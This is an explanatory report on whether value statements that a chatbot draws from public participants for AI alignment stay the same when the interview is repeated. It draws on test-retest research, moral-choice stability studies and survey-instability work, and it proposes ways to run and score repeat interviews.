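# Reliability of values gathered from a crowd by chatbot interview

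## How a chatbot interview records a value, and what reliability means

Developers of AI systems sometimes ask the public how those systems should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and made changes in response to the disagreements. This kind of survey asks everyone the same questions. Some projects instead have a chatbot talk with each participant for a few minutes about one difficult request. A language model then turns the conversation into a value statement, a short text about what the participant cares about, which the project stores. The organisers combine hundreds of these statements into a group result meant to guide an AI system.

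Anyone who runs or judges such a project needs to know whether the value statements are reliable. The same person might end up with a different value if interviewed on another day, with a differently worded question, or by a different chatbot. Psychologists and test designers have worked on the same problem with questionnaires and exams for over a century. Few studies examine chatbot value interviews directly, so most of the useful evidence comes from that older work, from moral psychology, and from data on which AI responses people prefer.

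### From a contentious question to a values card

The running example here is Moral Graph Elicitation, a process that Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) designed and tried out with funding from OpenAI. Their paper, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, defines a value as a criterion that a person uses in making choices and that is not merely instrumental. For example, someone deciding whom to ask for advice may look for a friend who will be frank even when it hurts, because they think frankness between friends is part of living well. That criterion counts as a value, but checking who is free that afternoon does not, because it is only a means to getting the advice.

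Formally, an "attentional policy" is anything a person pays attention to when choosing. It is "constitutive" if the person regards attending to it as part of living well. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in one kind of choice. Slogans and rules therefore do not count as values. *OpenAI x DFT*, an earlier report on the same trial by the Meaning Alignment Institute, the organisation behind the process, gives the example of a participant who thinks ChatGPT should send a troubled user to a local religious leader. This is a rule, and the value under it might be that the user should have wise mentors in her life.

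Values defined this way are narrow. Klingefjord and colleagues show how "honesty" can turn into three separate values: matching claims to evidence, speaking so that the other person can reply, and staying true to oneself. Narrow values are more useful for guiding a model, but they are harder to record consistently, because the same person can more easily be assigned a neighbouring value in a second interview.

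The interview begins with a contentious message that a user might send to ChatGPT. In the trial, each participant picked one of three messages. In the first, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In the second, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave properly when he refuses to do his homework and spends his time at the computer. In the third, a user asks for a description of the weapons the January 6th rioters used. The chatbot then asks the participant what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

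Few people answer that in terms of what they attend to, so the chatbot follows up. Its instructions give it four kinds of question:

- It usually starts by asking what the participant pays attention to when choosing by the value they are trying to express.
- If the participant offers a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects, and what the participant looks at in deciding that the rule is right.
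- It can ask for a personal story, a time when the participant lived by this value or a similar one.
- If no story comes to mind, it can ask about someone the participant admires for embodying the value, and what that person would attend to.

When the chatbot has a list of things the participant attends to, it checks that they matter in themselves. A second prompt then turns the list into a values card, the form of value statement that this process uses. A card has a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. Here is one from the homework scenario, slightly condensed:

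| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Inspiring Discipline |
| Summary | ChatGPT should inspire discipline and help to instil it |
| Things to attend to | Examples of discipline that might inspire the user; role models who show it; ways of instilling it; the sense of achievement that follows disciplined action |

The participant reads the card and can ask for changes until satisfied, though the card shown may be an earlier participant's if the software has judged the two values to be the same. Finally, participants read three short machine-written stories in which a fictional person moves from one card to another, such as from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity", and vote on whether that person became wiser. If enough of them agree, the process links the two cards. The linked cards form the "moral graph".

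Klingefjord and colleagues ran the process with 500 Americans, recruited through the online participant pool Prolific to match the population on age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes for the whole process, including voting. About 97% arrived at a values card, and after merging there were 85 distinct cards. The 97% figure is good evidence that ordinary people can get through such an interview, but it doesn't measure whether they would arrive at the same card twice, and Klingefjord and colleagues report no repeat interviews.

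GPT-4 conducted the conversations. Newer models have long since replaced it, and a current one may ask better questions and write smoother cards. No one knows whether it would write the same cards for the same people.

### Other ways of collecting views from a crowd

Polis is an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) used it in *Collective Constitutional AI* to gather principles for training a chatbot. In their study, 1,002 US adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes of "agree", "disagree" or "pass". The organisers then removed or rewrote statements by hand until 275 remained. Voting on a fixed sentence is very similar to answering a survey question, so survey research on how often people change their answers applies almost directly to these votes.

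The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system described in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), drafts statements for small groups. Each member writes a paragraph of opinion, a language model drafts many candidate group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members then rank the leading drafts and write critiques of the winner, and the system revises it. The original experiments, reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants, and people preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That finding helps in judging how people respond to fluent machine-written text, but it helps less in judging whether one person's value is repeatable, because participants write their own opinions and the machine drafts only for the group.

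A third approach is to ask people for ratings. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank four chatbot responses to each prompt and then rate six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10. Participants could also add their own criteria. Language models, with some human review, then cleaned and condensed the criteria.

Like the interview, all of these processes depend on people judging an unfamiliar case on the spot, so evidence about such judgements carries over from one process to another. The interview adds a conversation that takes a different course for each participant, and a personal statement that a machine writes and the participant then approves. Surveys and votes have no close counterpart to either, so evidence from them is least informative about these steps.

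### Reliability, validity and the common ways of checking them

Traub and Rowley (1991) introduce reliability with the example of two vehicles that someone repeatedly tries to start under similar circumstances. The reliable vehicle behaves the same way each time. Livingston's *Test Reliability* (2018) defines the reliability of test scores as their consistency across different occasions, editions of the test and raters. In a value interview, the counterparts are another day, another wording of the scenario, and another chatbot or another model reading the transcript.

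The arithmetic is easiest to see with a physical quantity. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, take a person's height and write each ruler reading as

reading = true height + error

If the errors are random and centred on zero, the average of many readings approaches the true height. Classical test theory, the oldest branch of the statistics of testing, treats scores in the same way and defines a reliability coefficient for a group of people:

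reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

Suppose people's true scores have a variance of 8 and error adds a variance of 2. The observed variance is then 10, and the reliability is 8/10, or 0.8. A reliability of 1 means that all the differences in the scores are true differences between people, and a reliability of 0 means that they are all error.

In *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, Lee and Harris (2025) define a "true score" as the average a person would get over many repetitions of the measurement, and they warn against reading it as the definitive fact that the test is meant to find. They add that no single definition of a repetition is correct. The investigator decides which conditions may vary, and whatever may vary counts as a source of error. In a value interview, this choice determines what the organisers are testing. If a repetition means the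 same chatbot and the same scenario a week later, they are testing whether their own procedure gives steady results. If it means any competent chatbot and any fair wording of the scenario, they are testing whether the card depends more on the person than on the procedure. The second test is more demanding, and it is closer to what people assume when they read that a card expresses what a participant values.

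Unlike heights, value cards cannot be averaged or subtracted from one another. To compute an agreement rate, someone must first decide when two cards express the same value. A loose rule will produce a higher rate than a strict one from the same interviews.

Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, and it is separate from reliability. Jacobs and Wallach use the example of heights on dating websites. According to research they cite, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. If a man always adds five centimetres, his answers are consistent but wrong, and averaging them does not remove the error. Lee and Harris explain that bias can damage validity without lowering reliability. They add that bias can even raise the reliability coefficient when its size differs from person to person, because the calculation counts a stable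 distortion as a stable difference between people. For example, an interviewer that steered religious participants towards one card and secular participants towards another, whatever they told it, would look very reliable.

Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge a validity problem. Their interviews collect the values people would use themselves, but a language model will apply them, and the best values for a model may differ from the best values for a person. For example, a therapist and a chatbot may have different proper roles. Repeating the interviews, however often, would not reveal this problem.

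Researchers usually estimate reliability in one of three ways.

Test-retest reliability is the agreement between two measurements of the same people at different times. For example, weighing a person on two successive mornings tests the reliability of the bathroom scales. If the two readings are three months apart, any difference may be partly or entirely due to a real change in weight.

With parallel forms, the same people take two differently worded versions of a test meant to measure the same thing. Traub and Rowley show scores from 199 eighth-grade pupils who sat two mathematics tests designed to cover the same skills at equal difficulty. Many pupils scored about the same on both, but a small number improved greatly. Looking only at the class average would have missed those pupils. Similarly, a project that compares only two group results, and never two cards from the same person, could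 miss people whose cards differ.

Internal consistency is how closely the items meant to measure one thing agree with each other. A restaurant's feedback form might ask whether the food tasted good, whether it arrived hot and whether the diner would order it again. If diners who give a high mark on one question tend to give high marks on the others, the form is internally consistent. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which is convenient because it needs only one sitting. Lee and Harris point out that alpha from a single sitting leaves out all the error that comes from the occasion, so it is likely to overstate reliability for anyone who wants to know whether scores would repeat. In *AI and My Values* (2026), values that a language model inferred from chats had a median internal consistency of .78, against .72 for a standard questionnaire. The inferred scores were internally consistent,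 but these figures don't show whether a second round of chats would reproduce them.

A single values card does not allow even this check, because it is one answer to one question. Test designers expect such short measures to be noisy. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that a test with reliability *r*, made *k* times as long, will have reliability *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.5 should therefore raise its reliability to about 0.67. *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?* (2026) analysed 889 datasets and found that lengthening a test brings roughly half the predicted improvement, partly because the added questions differ in content from the old ones. Half the gain in this example would bring the reliability to about 0.58. These results come from scored tests and apply to interviews only by analogy, but they give no reason to expect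 high reliability from one card after one short chat. They also suggest that a second scenario would help less than an organiser might hope, because it would add new moral content as well as a second measurement.

### Where variation can enter

In Moral Graph Elicitation a stored card, and the group result built on it, can come out differently for at least six reasons.

- The person. The chatbot asks for memories, and the story that happens to come to mind may decide the card. People also change their minds for good reasons, and the interview may itself be one of the causes: the Meaning Alignment Institute found that 71% of participants thought the process had clarified their thinking. A second interview therefore meets someone whom the first may have changed.
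- The question. One scenario mentions that the girl is Christian. Without that word, participants might talk about her age, her health or her family. Participants in the trial also chose their own scenario, so a repeat interview would have to keep that choice fixed. A different scenario ought to produce a different card, given that the designers regard values as tied to context.
- The chatbot. It makes up its follow-up questions as it goes, and each depends on the previous answer, so a small difference early on can lead to a different conversation. Chance plays a part too, since language models, as Tessler and colleagues note, do not follow fixed, deterministic rules in producing text. A change of model or of instructions alters the interviewer for everyone.
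- The extraction. This is the step in which a language model turns the transcript into a card. Two runs on the same transcript may select different remarks, or give the same remarks a different title. The merging of similar cards adds a further judgement by a model.
- The edit. One participant reworks the draft line by line, and another accepts it to be done. Identical drafts can become different cards because of the effort people put in that day.
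- The aggregation. Even with every card fixed, the group result can depend on who votes on which stories and on the rule for counting the votes.

One interview per person mixes the first five of these together. If a participant came back and received a different card, nobody could tell from the two cards alone whether the participant had changed, the conversation had gone differently or the extraction had picked out another sentence. Generalizability theory, which Lee and Harris describe as an extension of classical test theory, deals with this by varying one condition while holding the others fixed and estimating how much of the error each contributes. A team can do some of this work without participants by running the extraction again on stored transcripts and counting how many cards change.

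A large sample reduces some of these errors but not others. A participant's passing mood is close to random error, so across 500 people much of its effect should cancel out in the group result. The interviewer's habits will not cancel out, because all 500 people talked to the same model under the same instructions. If GPT-4 tended to interpret whatever people told it as concern for feelings, that tendency would affect every card, and recruiting 5,000 people would only measure the biased result more precisely. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech* describes a chatbot that double-checks that it is not planting values in people's minds or settling for one that merely sounds good. But this relies on the chatbot to check its own influence, and an outside comparison, such as a second chatbot with different habits, would provide much stronger evidence.

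### Why satisfied participants are not evidence of reliability

The trial's most prominent results concern how participants felt about it. Nearly nine in ten felt well represented by the process, and it scored higher on the relevant survey questions than two Polis exercises that Klingefjord and colleagues ran for comparison. These results are useful evidence of whether people will accept such a process, but they don't show that the cards are right or stable.

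Reliability compares two measurements of the same person, so a satisfaction question asked after a single interview cannot measure it. Imagine a parent with six sincere concerns about the boy who will not do his homework: discipline, curiosity, his health, his sleep, trust within the family and his future. Suppose each interview brings out one of the six at random and turns it into a well-written card. The parent would approve of the card every time, because every card would be true, but the chance that two interviews produced the same card would be only one in six. Reliability can also be high when approval is low, as when a clumsy interviewer gives a person the same unsatisfying card every time.

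Evidence from the trial suggests that people accept cards quite broadly. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mixture of cards, some written for the scenario they had chosen and some for the other two, and asked which would be wise to apply in their own scenario. Participants picked 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the other two. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that cards generalise to new situations, and it may be, but the result is equally consistent with many cards being agreeable enough to suit almost any situation. The software had also chosen the cards for their similarity to the participant's own card, which would narrow any gap between the two groups of cards. The result concerns other people's cards, so it does not settle how people treat their own, but it is a reason to be cautious about what a "yes" to a card means.

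Satisfaction also reflects things that have little to do with the card. Participants wrote that the process was interesting, that they were honoured to take part and would have liked to do more. An enjoyable conversation with an attentive listener could produce such comments whatever value it ended on. The institute also warns that participants had judged only the process, without using a model trained on its results, and that their satisfaction would probably fall once the results had consequences some of them disliked. The ratings would then drop even though the cards had not changed.

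## How often people answer differently when asked again

No published study appears to have interviewed the same people twice with a chatbot about their values and compared the cards it wrote. Designers therefore have to use other kinds of repeated questioning to estimate how often answers change. The closest in subject are experiments that give people the same moral choice several times over a week or two. Value questionnaires and general social surveys add figures for broader attitudes. None of these involves a free conversation or a machine-written card.

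### Repeated choices about who gets a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to decide, from a few facts about each, which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the second of their two experiments, the facts were the years of life the patient would gain, the number of elderly dependents, the time on the waiting list, the hours the patient could work afterwards and the degree of obesity. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, three with an obvious answer and three meant to divide opinion. The researchers varied the order of the facts and the positions of the two patients to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

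The experiments had 30 and 82 recruits. Many did not finish, and the results come from the 19 and 52 people who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers. For each repeated pair, Boerstler and colleagues calculated response stability, the share of times a person gives their most common answer. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 has a stability of 80%. With only two options, stability cannot fall below 50%.

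In the second experiment, stability averaged about 99% on the obvious pairs and 86 to 88% on the contested ones. Stability was higher, 90 to 95%, on the first experiment's three supposedly contested pairs, but only one of them really divided the participants, and that pair had the lowest stability. Moral Graph Elicitation deliberately starts from contentious messages, so the figures for contested pairs are the better guide to its stability.

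Individuals varied widely around these averages. On each contested pair in the second experiment, between 15 and 23 people chose the same patient every time, while three or four split their choices almost evenly. Only 5 of the 52 people were consistent every time on all six pairs.

Few of the changed answers seem to be accidental. In the second experiment, the software asked participants to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste does not seem to explain the changes either, since on all three contested pairs people took longer on average when they departed from their usual answer. On one of these pairs, they took 13.7 seconds when they departed from it and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it.

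Difficulty is a better explanation. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each fact, then added up a score for each patient. The closer two patients' scores were, the less stable the person's choice between them tended to be (on the contested pairs, the correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43). They point out that some of these people may have been indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients are equally deserving can alternate between them without changing their view. Similarly, a parent who cares equally about discipline and curiosity could end one interview with an "Inspiring Discipline" card and the next with an "Igniting Curiosity" card, and both could be accurate.

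Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and checked how often the models made the same prediction across all possible pairs of patients. In the second experiment, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, surprisingly close to the 73.4% for models of two different people. If a card from a person's second interview were only slightly more like their first card than a stranger's is, it would be hard to treat either as a personal statement. But the comparison probably understates how consistent people are, because the models of different people were fitted to all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person were fitted to one session each and so had less data. Even when a fixed rule generated the answers, models from different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs.

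### A larger group, and four patterns of change

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) was a follow-up with a similar design and many more participants. The 404 people in the analysis completed at least three sessions, about two days apart on average. They saw eight facts about each patient, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the two pairs in which seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

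Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed three sessions. If people who keep coming back are also more careful, the true rates of change are higher than 6 to 20%.

Answers were less stable when a person's scores for the two patients were close, and among people who based their decisions on more of the facts. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are more than random noise, because they vary with how people were thinking. But the link with close scores is weak evidence for this. Random noise would produce the same link, since it is more likely to change a close decision than a lopsided one.

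Keswani and colleagues then split participants at the median in two ways, by how stable their answers were and by how stable the models fitted to their successive sessions were.

| Answers | Fitted model | People | How they decided over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few facts, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Began with more facts, then narrowed in the same way |
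| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many facts, with little change in their weights |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most facts, and kept changing their weights |

The table does not show how many people are unreliable, because dividing a group at the median always puts about half of it on the "unstable" side. It does show that people's answers can change in different ways. People who narrowed their focus to one or two facts may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, and that researchers also need to record people's reasons. An interview records those reasons, which is an advantage over a list of choices, provided that someone compares them across two interviews.

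Unstable answers also affect the AI systems that learn from them. Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict participants' choices. With a separate model for each person, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. With a single language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points. Some of this extra error is unavoidable, because no model can predict random variation in a person's answers. But for the people unstable on both measures, predictions also tended to get worse as more time passed since the training session, which suggests that some of these people were changing how they decided.

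### Why 86% stability means about 76% agreement

Repeating an interview once shows whether a person's two answers match, but it doesn't measure that person's response stability. The two answers match less often than one would expect from the stability figures.

Suppose a person picks Patient A with probability 0.86 each time, and the two occasions are independent. The answers match if the person picks A twice or B twice:

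0.86² + 0.14² = 0.7396 + 0.0196 ≈ 0.76

If someone picks A with probability *p* each time, independently of their earlier answer, the chance that two answers differ is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Someone who picks A 86% of the time, for example, gives a different answer about 24% of the time when asked again.

| Response stability | Same answer twice | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| 99% (obvious kidney pairs) | 98% | 2% |
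| 94% (steadiest pair in the larger study) | 89% | 11% |
| 86% (contested pairs) | 76% | 24% |
| 80% (least steady pair in the larger study) | 68% | 32% |
| 50% (tossing a coin) | 50% | 50% |

The table assumes everyone in a group is equally stable. If people differ, the group's agreement rate is higher than the formula gives for their average stability. In the extreme case, 72% of people always give the same answer and 28% pick either answer with equal chance. Their average stability is still 86%, but their two answers match 86% of the time. Real groups lie between these cases, so an average stability of 86% implies agreement of between 76% and 86%.

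Stability figures from short studies make people look somewhat steadier than they are, because even a person who answers by tossing a coin will, by luck, give one answer more often than the other. On average, the more common answer will make up about 59% of the total over 20 answers and about 66% over six. In the larger kidney study, a participant with three sessions saw each pair six times.

In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, the political scientists Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few similar questions in between. Most of the questions were choices between descriptions of two political candidates or policies. Across 53 surveys, 23% of people on average gave a different answer the second time. In a 1948 American election survey, where people were asked about their vote twice, a month apart, the mismatch rate was between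 11% and 33%.

The 23% is close to the 24% calculated for contested kidney pairs, even though people were asked again only minutes later. People's politics don't change in minutes, so when answers differ after two weeks, the two weeks may not be the reason.

### Dilemmas and value questionnaires

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) describes a study that used six "sacrificial dilemmas", stories in which a character can save five people by causing one person's death. Participants rated whether the character should act, from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not), then rated the same stories again 6 to 8 days later with the characters' names changed.

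Among 288 participants, the correlation between the two sets of ratings averaged 0.66. On a typical dilemma, 49% of people changed their rating, and 14% reversed their answer, moving from one side of the scale to the other. The reversal rate ranged from 8% to 20% across the six dilemmas. The average reversal covered about three and a half points, which is more than a slight shift across the midpoint. 46% of people never reversed, and 33% did so on just one dilemma.

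How stable the answers look depends heavily on the matching rule. They look unstable if any change of rating counts (49%) and fairly stable if only a change of side counts (14%). The gap between rules could be wider for values cards, which can differ in far more ways than seven-point ratings.

Retest figures for questionnaires about general moral views give little support to the idea that people's underlying values are steadier than their verdicts on strange dilemmas. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks people how far they agree with general statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite retest correlations for it of 0.68 to 0.82 from its developers, Graham and colleagues, and 0.46 to 0.75 from Curry and colleagues. In a direct comparison, Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020) found that judgements about dilemmas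 and about the items of two moral questionnaires were similarly stable on three measures.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the best-known questionnaires on broad values such as security, achievement and benevolence. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* cites average retest correlations of 0.65 for the Schwartz Value Survey and 0.64 for his ten basic values, but doesn't give the time between tests. The paper's new values scale, which 184 people took twice, five weeks apart, had retest correlations of 0.60 to 0.69.

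Correlations can be converted only roughly into agreement rates. If scores follow a normal distribution, a retest correlation of 0.65 means that about 73% of people fall on the same side of the average both times. This is slightly below the agreement rate for contested kidney pairs, even though the scores combine several questions.

### A two-hour AI interview that nobody repeated

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the study that came closest to repeating an AI interview. An AI voice interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. It followed a fixed script but made up its own follow-up questions, much as the chatbot in Moral Graph Elicitation does. Participants then answered a long survey, took a personality test and played games for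 real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, people gave the same answer 79.5% of the time when asked again. Some agreement is expected because many of these questions have a popular answer. Guessing the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time. Personality scores were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.95, partly because the test uses 44 questions to measure only five traits.

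Park and colleagues wanted these figures to help them judge how well a language model could use the interview to predict a person's survey answers. They reasoned that a model shouldn't be expected to match people's answers better than people match their own. When they deleted a random 80% of each transcript, leaving the equivalent of about 24 minutes, the accuracy of the predictions fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a short conversation can evidently carry a lot of information about a person. But those 24 minutes were drawn from across a conversation about the person's whole life, while a value interview spends its 15 minutes on one scenario and reduces the result to one card.

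For a contested question with two possible answers, a designer should plan for about one person in four to answer differently the second time. The figure may be closer to one in ten when the case is fairly clear, and one in three when it is very finely balanced. No one has measured this rate for values cards. It is probably above one in four, unless the rule for matching cards is loose, because cards can differ in more ways than two-option answers can, and the chatbot and the extraction add further variation.

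### Why answers change, and what to expect from a 15-minute chat

The oldest explanation for changed answers is that many people have no real opinion. Philip Converse argued in 1964, from repeated election surveys, that much of the public had "non-attitudes" on major issues and answered more or less at random. If this held for value interviews, many people's second card would resemble their first no more than a stranger's card does. Asking these people to think more carefully would not help, because they would have no underlying value to report.

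This is too bleak as a general account. People who answered at random would not choose the same patient 99% of the time on the obvious pairs. Jenke and King also cite decades of research in which ordinary people show genuine preferences that they rarely change without a reason. If non-attitudes were the main cause, people who know little about politics should also give much less stable answers than people who know a lot, but studies comparing the two groups have had mixed results. The idea is still plausible for part of the interview, because few participants will have thought about what a chatbot should say to someone else's child, though most have thought about raising children.

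John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that people have too many opinions rather than too few. In their theory, a person holds conflicting considerations and answers from whichever are in mind at the time. The parent with six sincere concerns about homework is an example. If the theory is right, an interviewer that draws out several concerns before settling on one should get steadier results than one that pursues the first story the participant tells.

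Jenke and King tested a version of the idea that answers change because different considerations come to mind. If that is right, showing people the same reminder each time they are asked should make their answers more alike. Jenke and King tried five kinds of reminder, including ones about candidates' age, race and gender, and found almost no effect. This counts against the theory as an explanation of quick choices between candidates. It is weaker evidence about interviews, where people search their memories for several minutes and a single story can shape the rest of the conversation.

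Another possibility is that people build a preference while answering, using whatever the question provides. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues report six studies with 719 participants in which which of two actions people judged more moral could reverse depending on how the researchers asked them to evaluate the actions. If values form this way during a chat, high agreement between a person's two interviews would partly reflect the use of the same script. Participants might also form a value in the first interview and repeat it in the second, in which case the match between their answers would be little evidence of what they cared about before taking part.

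Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people make decisions. In one of their experiments, they told participants that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being the better choice, and that nothing else was known. Participants then voted in four such contests. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of being right, but 45% of participants did something else. The average across eight similar experiments was about 50%. Some participants may have been hedging on purpose rather than choosing randomly, particularly in a version that let them divide ten votes between the candidates. Still, the results suggest that people often vary their answers even when they have the same information each time and one option is clearly best.

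On this account, some disagreement between two interviews is unavoidable, however good the chatbot is, but designers can avoid adding to it. When Jenke and King gave people only two seconds to answer, about half changed their answer, as would happen if they tossed a coin each time. Among people free to take their time, the rate levelled off at about 22% once they had spent around ten seconds on the question. People also changed their answers more often on harder questions. Almost nobody gave a different answer about their gender, but 53% did on a long question that asked them to place themselves on a seven-point scale of views about environmental regulation. "What should ChatGPT consider in its reply?" is short, but it asks for an unfamiliar kind of answer, so it is probably closer to the harder questions.

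Finally, people's broad values may really change. Someone may become more religious, have a child or lose faith in an institution, and a different card would then be correct. Such changes should be uncommon over a few weeks, more common over years, and lasting. The changes that researchers observe over short periods do not fit this pattern. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought back 241 of their participants for a third round, those who had changed their ratings between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change them again. Only 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on any of them, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. Such self-reports are unreliable, and a third interview would give better evidence of whether a change had lasted. But a lasting change in values is one of the less likely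 reasons for a participant to receive a different card after two weeks.

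## Repeating the interview and measuring agreement

A team has to interview people twice and compare the cards to find out how often a chatbot interview gives the same person the same value. Questionnaire research, experiments with repeated moral choices, and work on language models as judges offer guidance on how to do this.

### Running the second interview

The second interview should repeat everything the organisers control. Participants should get the same scenario as before, even if they chose it from a list the first time. The chatbot and the model that writes the card should both keep the same version and instructions. AI companies update and retire their models, so the organisers should record the exact versions and finish both rounds while those versions are still available. The chatbot's follow-up questions will still differ, and the measured agreement should reflect that variation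 because it affects everyone in the real process.

Two features of Moral Graph Elicitation would distort a retest. One is the merging of similar cards. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, the software writes a draft card that the participant doesn't see, then searches a shared pool of earlier cards. If one seems to express the same value, the participant sees that card instead. The pool starts empty and grows with each participant, so someone who says exactly the same thing twice could see two different cards if a closer match joined the pool between the interviews. Merging can also hide a real difference by replacing two unlike drafts with one popular card. For both reasons, a retest should compare the drafts rather than the cards participants see.

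The other feature is the final vote on which cards are wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 write stories for the vote to make each move from one card to another look like a plausible gain in wisdom, and the software picks stories close to the participant's own value. A parent who reads about someone moving from discipline to curiosity may well talk about curiosity when interviewed again two weeks later. The team can postpone the vote until after the last interview, or give it to a random half of the participants and measure its effect.

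*Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* (Valera) describes a trade-off in choosing the interval for tests in general. People who return within a few days may remember their answers, which makes the test look more reliable than it is. After several months, some of them will have changed, which makes it look less reliable than it is. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2026) retested people on a 13-question scale after one or two weeks. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.70 after one week and 0.65 after two. The margins of error overlap widely, and different people took part at each interval, so there is little sign that the extra week mattered. Single questions were less reliable than the whole scale, as short measures usually are, with reliabilities between 0.36 and 0.64 after two weeks.

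Personal stories are probably easier to remember than ratings, so two weeks between value interviews seems better than one. A team could also randomly assign people to return after two days or a month. Fading memory and real change would both lower agreement in the later group. If agreement is about the same in both groups, neither fading memory nor real change is having much effect.

The sample size depends on how precise the estimate has to be. With 100 people and an agreement rate of 70%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 79%. Narrowing the interval to five points either side takes about 320 people. Lau and colleagues expected a reliability of 0.80 and wanted a 95% interval 0.15 wide, so they calculated that they needed 89 people to complete both rounds.

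Many people will not return for a second interview. In the larger kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 people completed all five sessions, about one in nine of those who passed the attention checks. Two interviews should lose fewer people, but those who return may have more settled views than those who don't. The team should check whether the two groups differed in their first cards or in the effort they put into the first interview. It can also report the lowest and highest possible match rates for everyone who did the first interview. If 150 people do the first interview, 100 return, and 70 of them get matching cards, the rate for all 150 could be anywhere from 47%, if none of the missing people would have matched, to 80%, if all of them would have.

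Participants should not see their first card until the second one is final. Someone who sees it earlier is deciding whether to approve an old text, which is much easier than producing the same value again. Once the second card is final, the participant can compare the two and help judge whether they match.

### Deciding whether two cards match

Two cards from the same person will rarely have the same wording, so the team needs a rule for when they express the same value. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote one for merging cards from different people. It has four conditions:

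- Someone told to follow one card would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone told to follow the other.
- A person who produced one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- The people behind the cards would regard any difference between the two lists as an oversight, and would agree to correct it.

This is a strict rule, and a retest could adopt it. But the second and fourth conditions are about how the participants would react, so an outside judge can only guess whether they are met.

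The most trustworthy outside judges are people who read pairs of cards without knowing where each pair came from. A judge who knew that one person had produced both cards might look for similarities. Half of the pairs come from one person's two interviews, and half come from two people who discussed the same scenario. The pairs from different people show how often cards match by coincidence. At least two judges should rate each pair independently so that the team can report how often they disagree.

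A language model can apply the same rule to thousands of pairs at little cost. However, it may share tendencies with the model that wrote the cards, and no published study appears to report how accurately a model matches values cards. In a related task, Lau and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 score 191 short pieces of writing for depth of reflection. The models' scores agreed well (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement). Newer models might agree more closely, but two models can make the same mistakes, so people still need to check a sample.

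Comparing embeddings is cheaper still. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Klingefjord and colleagues use the distance between embeddings only to make a shortlist, which a model then checks against the four conditions. Distance alone would be a poor test because all the cards from the abortion scenario share a topic, so a card about helping the girl follow her church's teaching might be close to one about helping her question it. Any cut-off for "same" would also be arbitrary. A team can avoid choosing one by counting how often a person's second card is closer to their own first card than to a random stranger's. If the cards contained nothing personal, this would happen half the time.

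Participants can also act as judges. After the second interview, the software shows them their first card among five decoys, which are cards from other people who discussed the same scenario. Someone who guesses will pick the right card one time in six. If 60% pick correctly, and everyone who fails to recognise their card guesses, then about 52% recognised it:

(0.60 − 0.167) ÷ (1 − 0.167) ≈ 0.52

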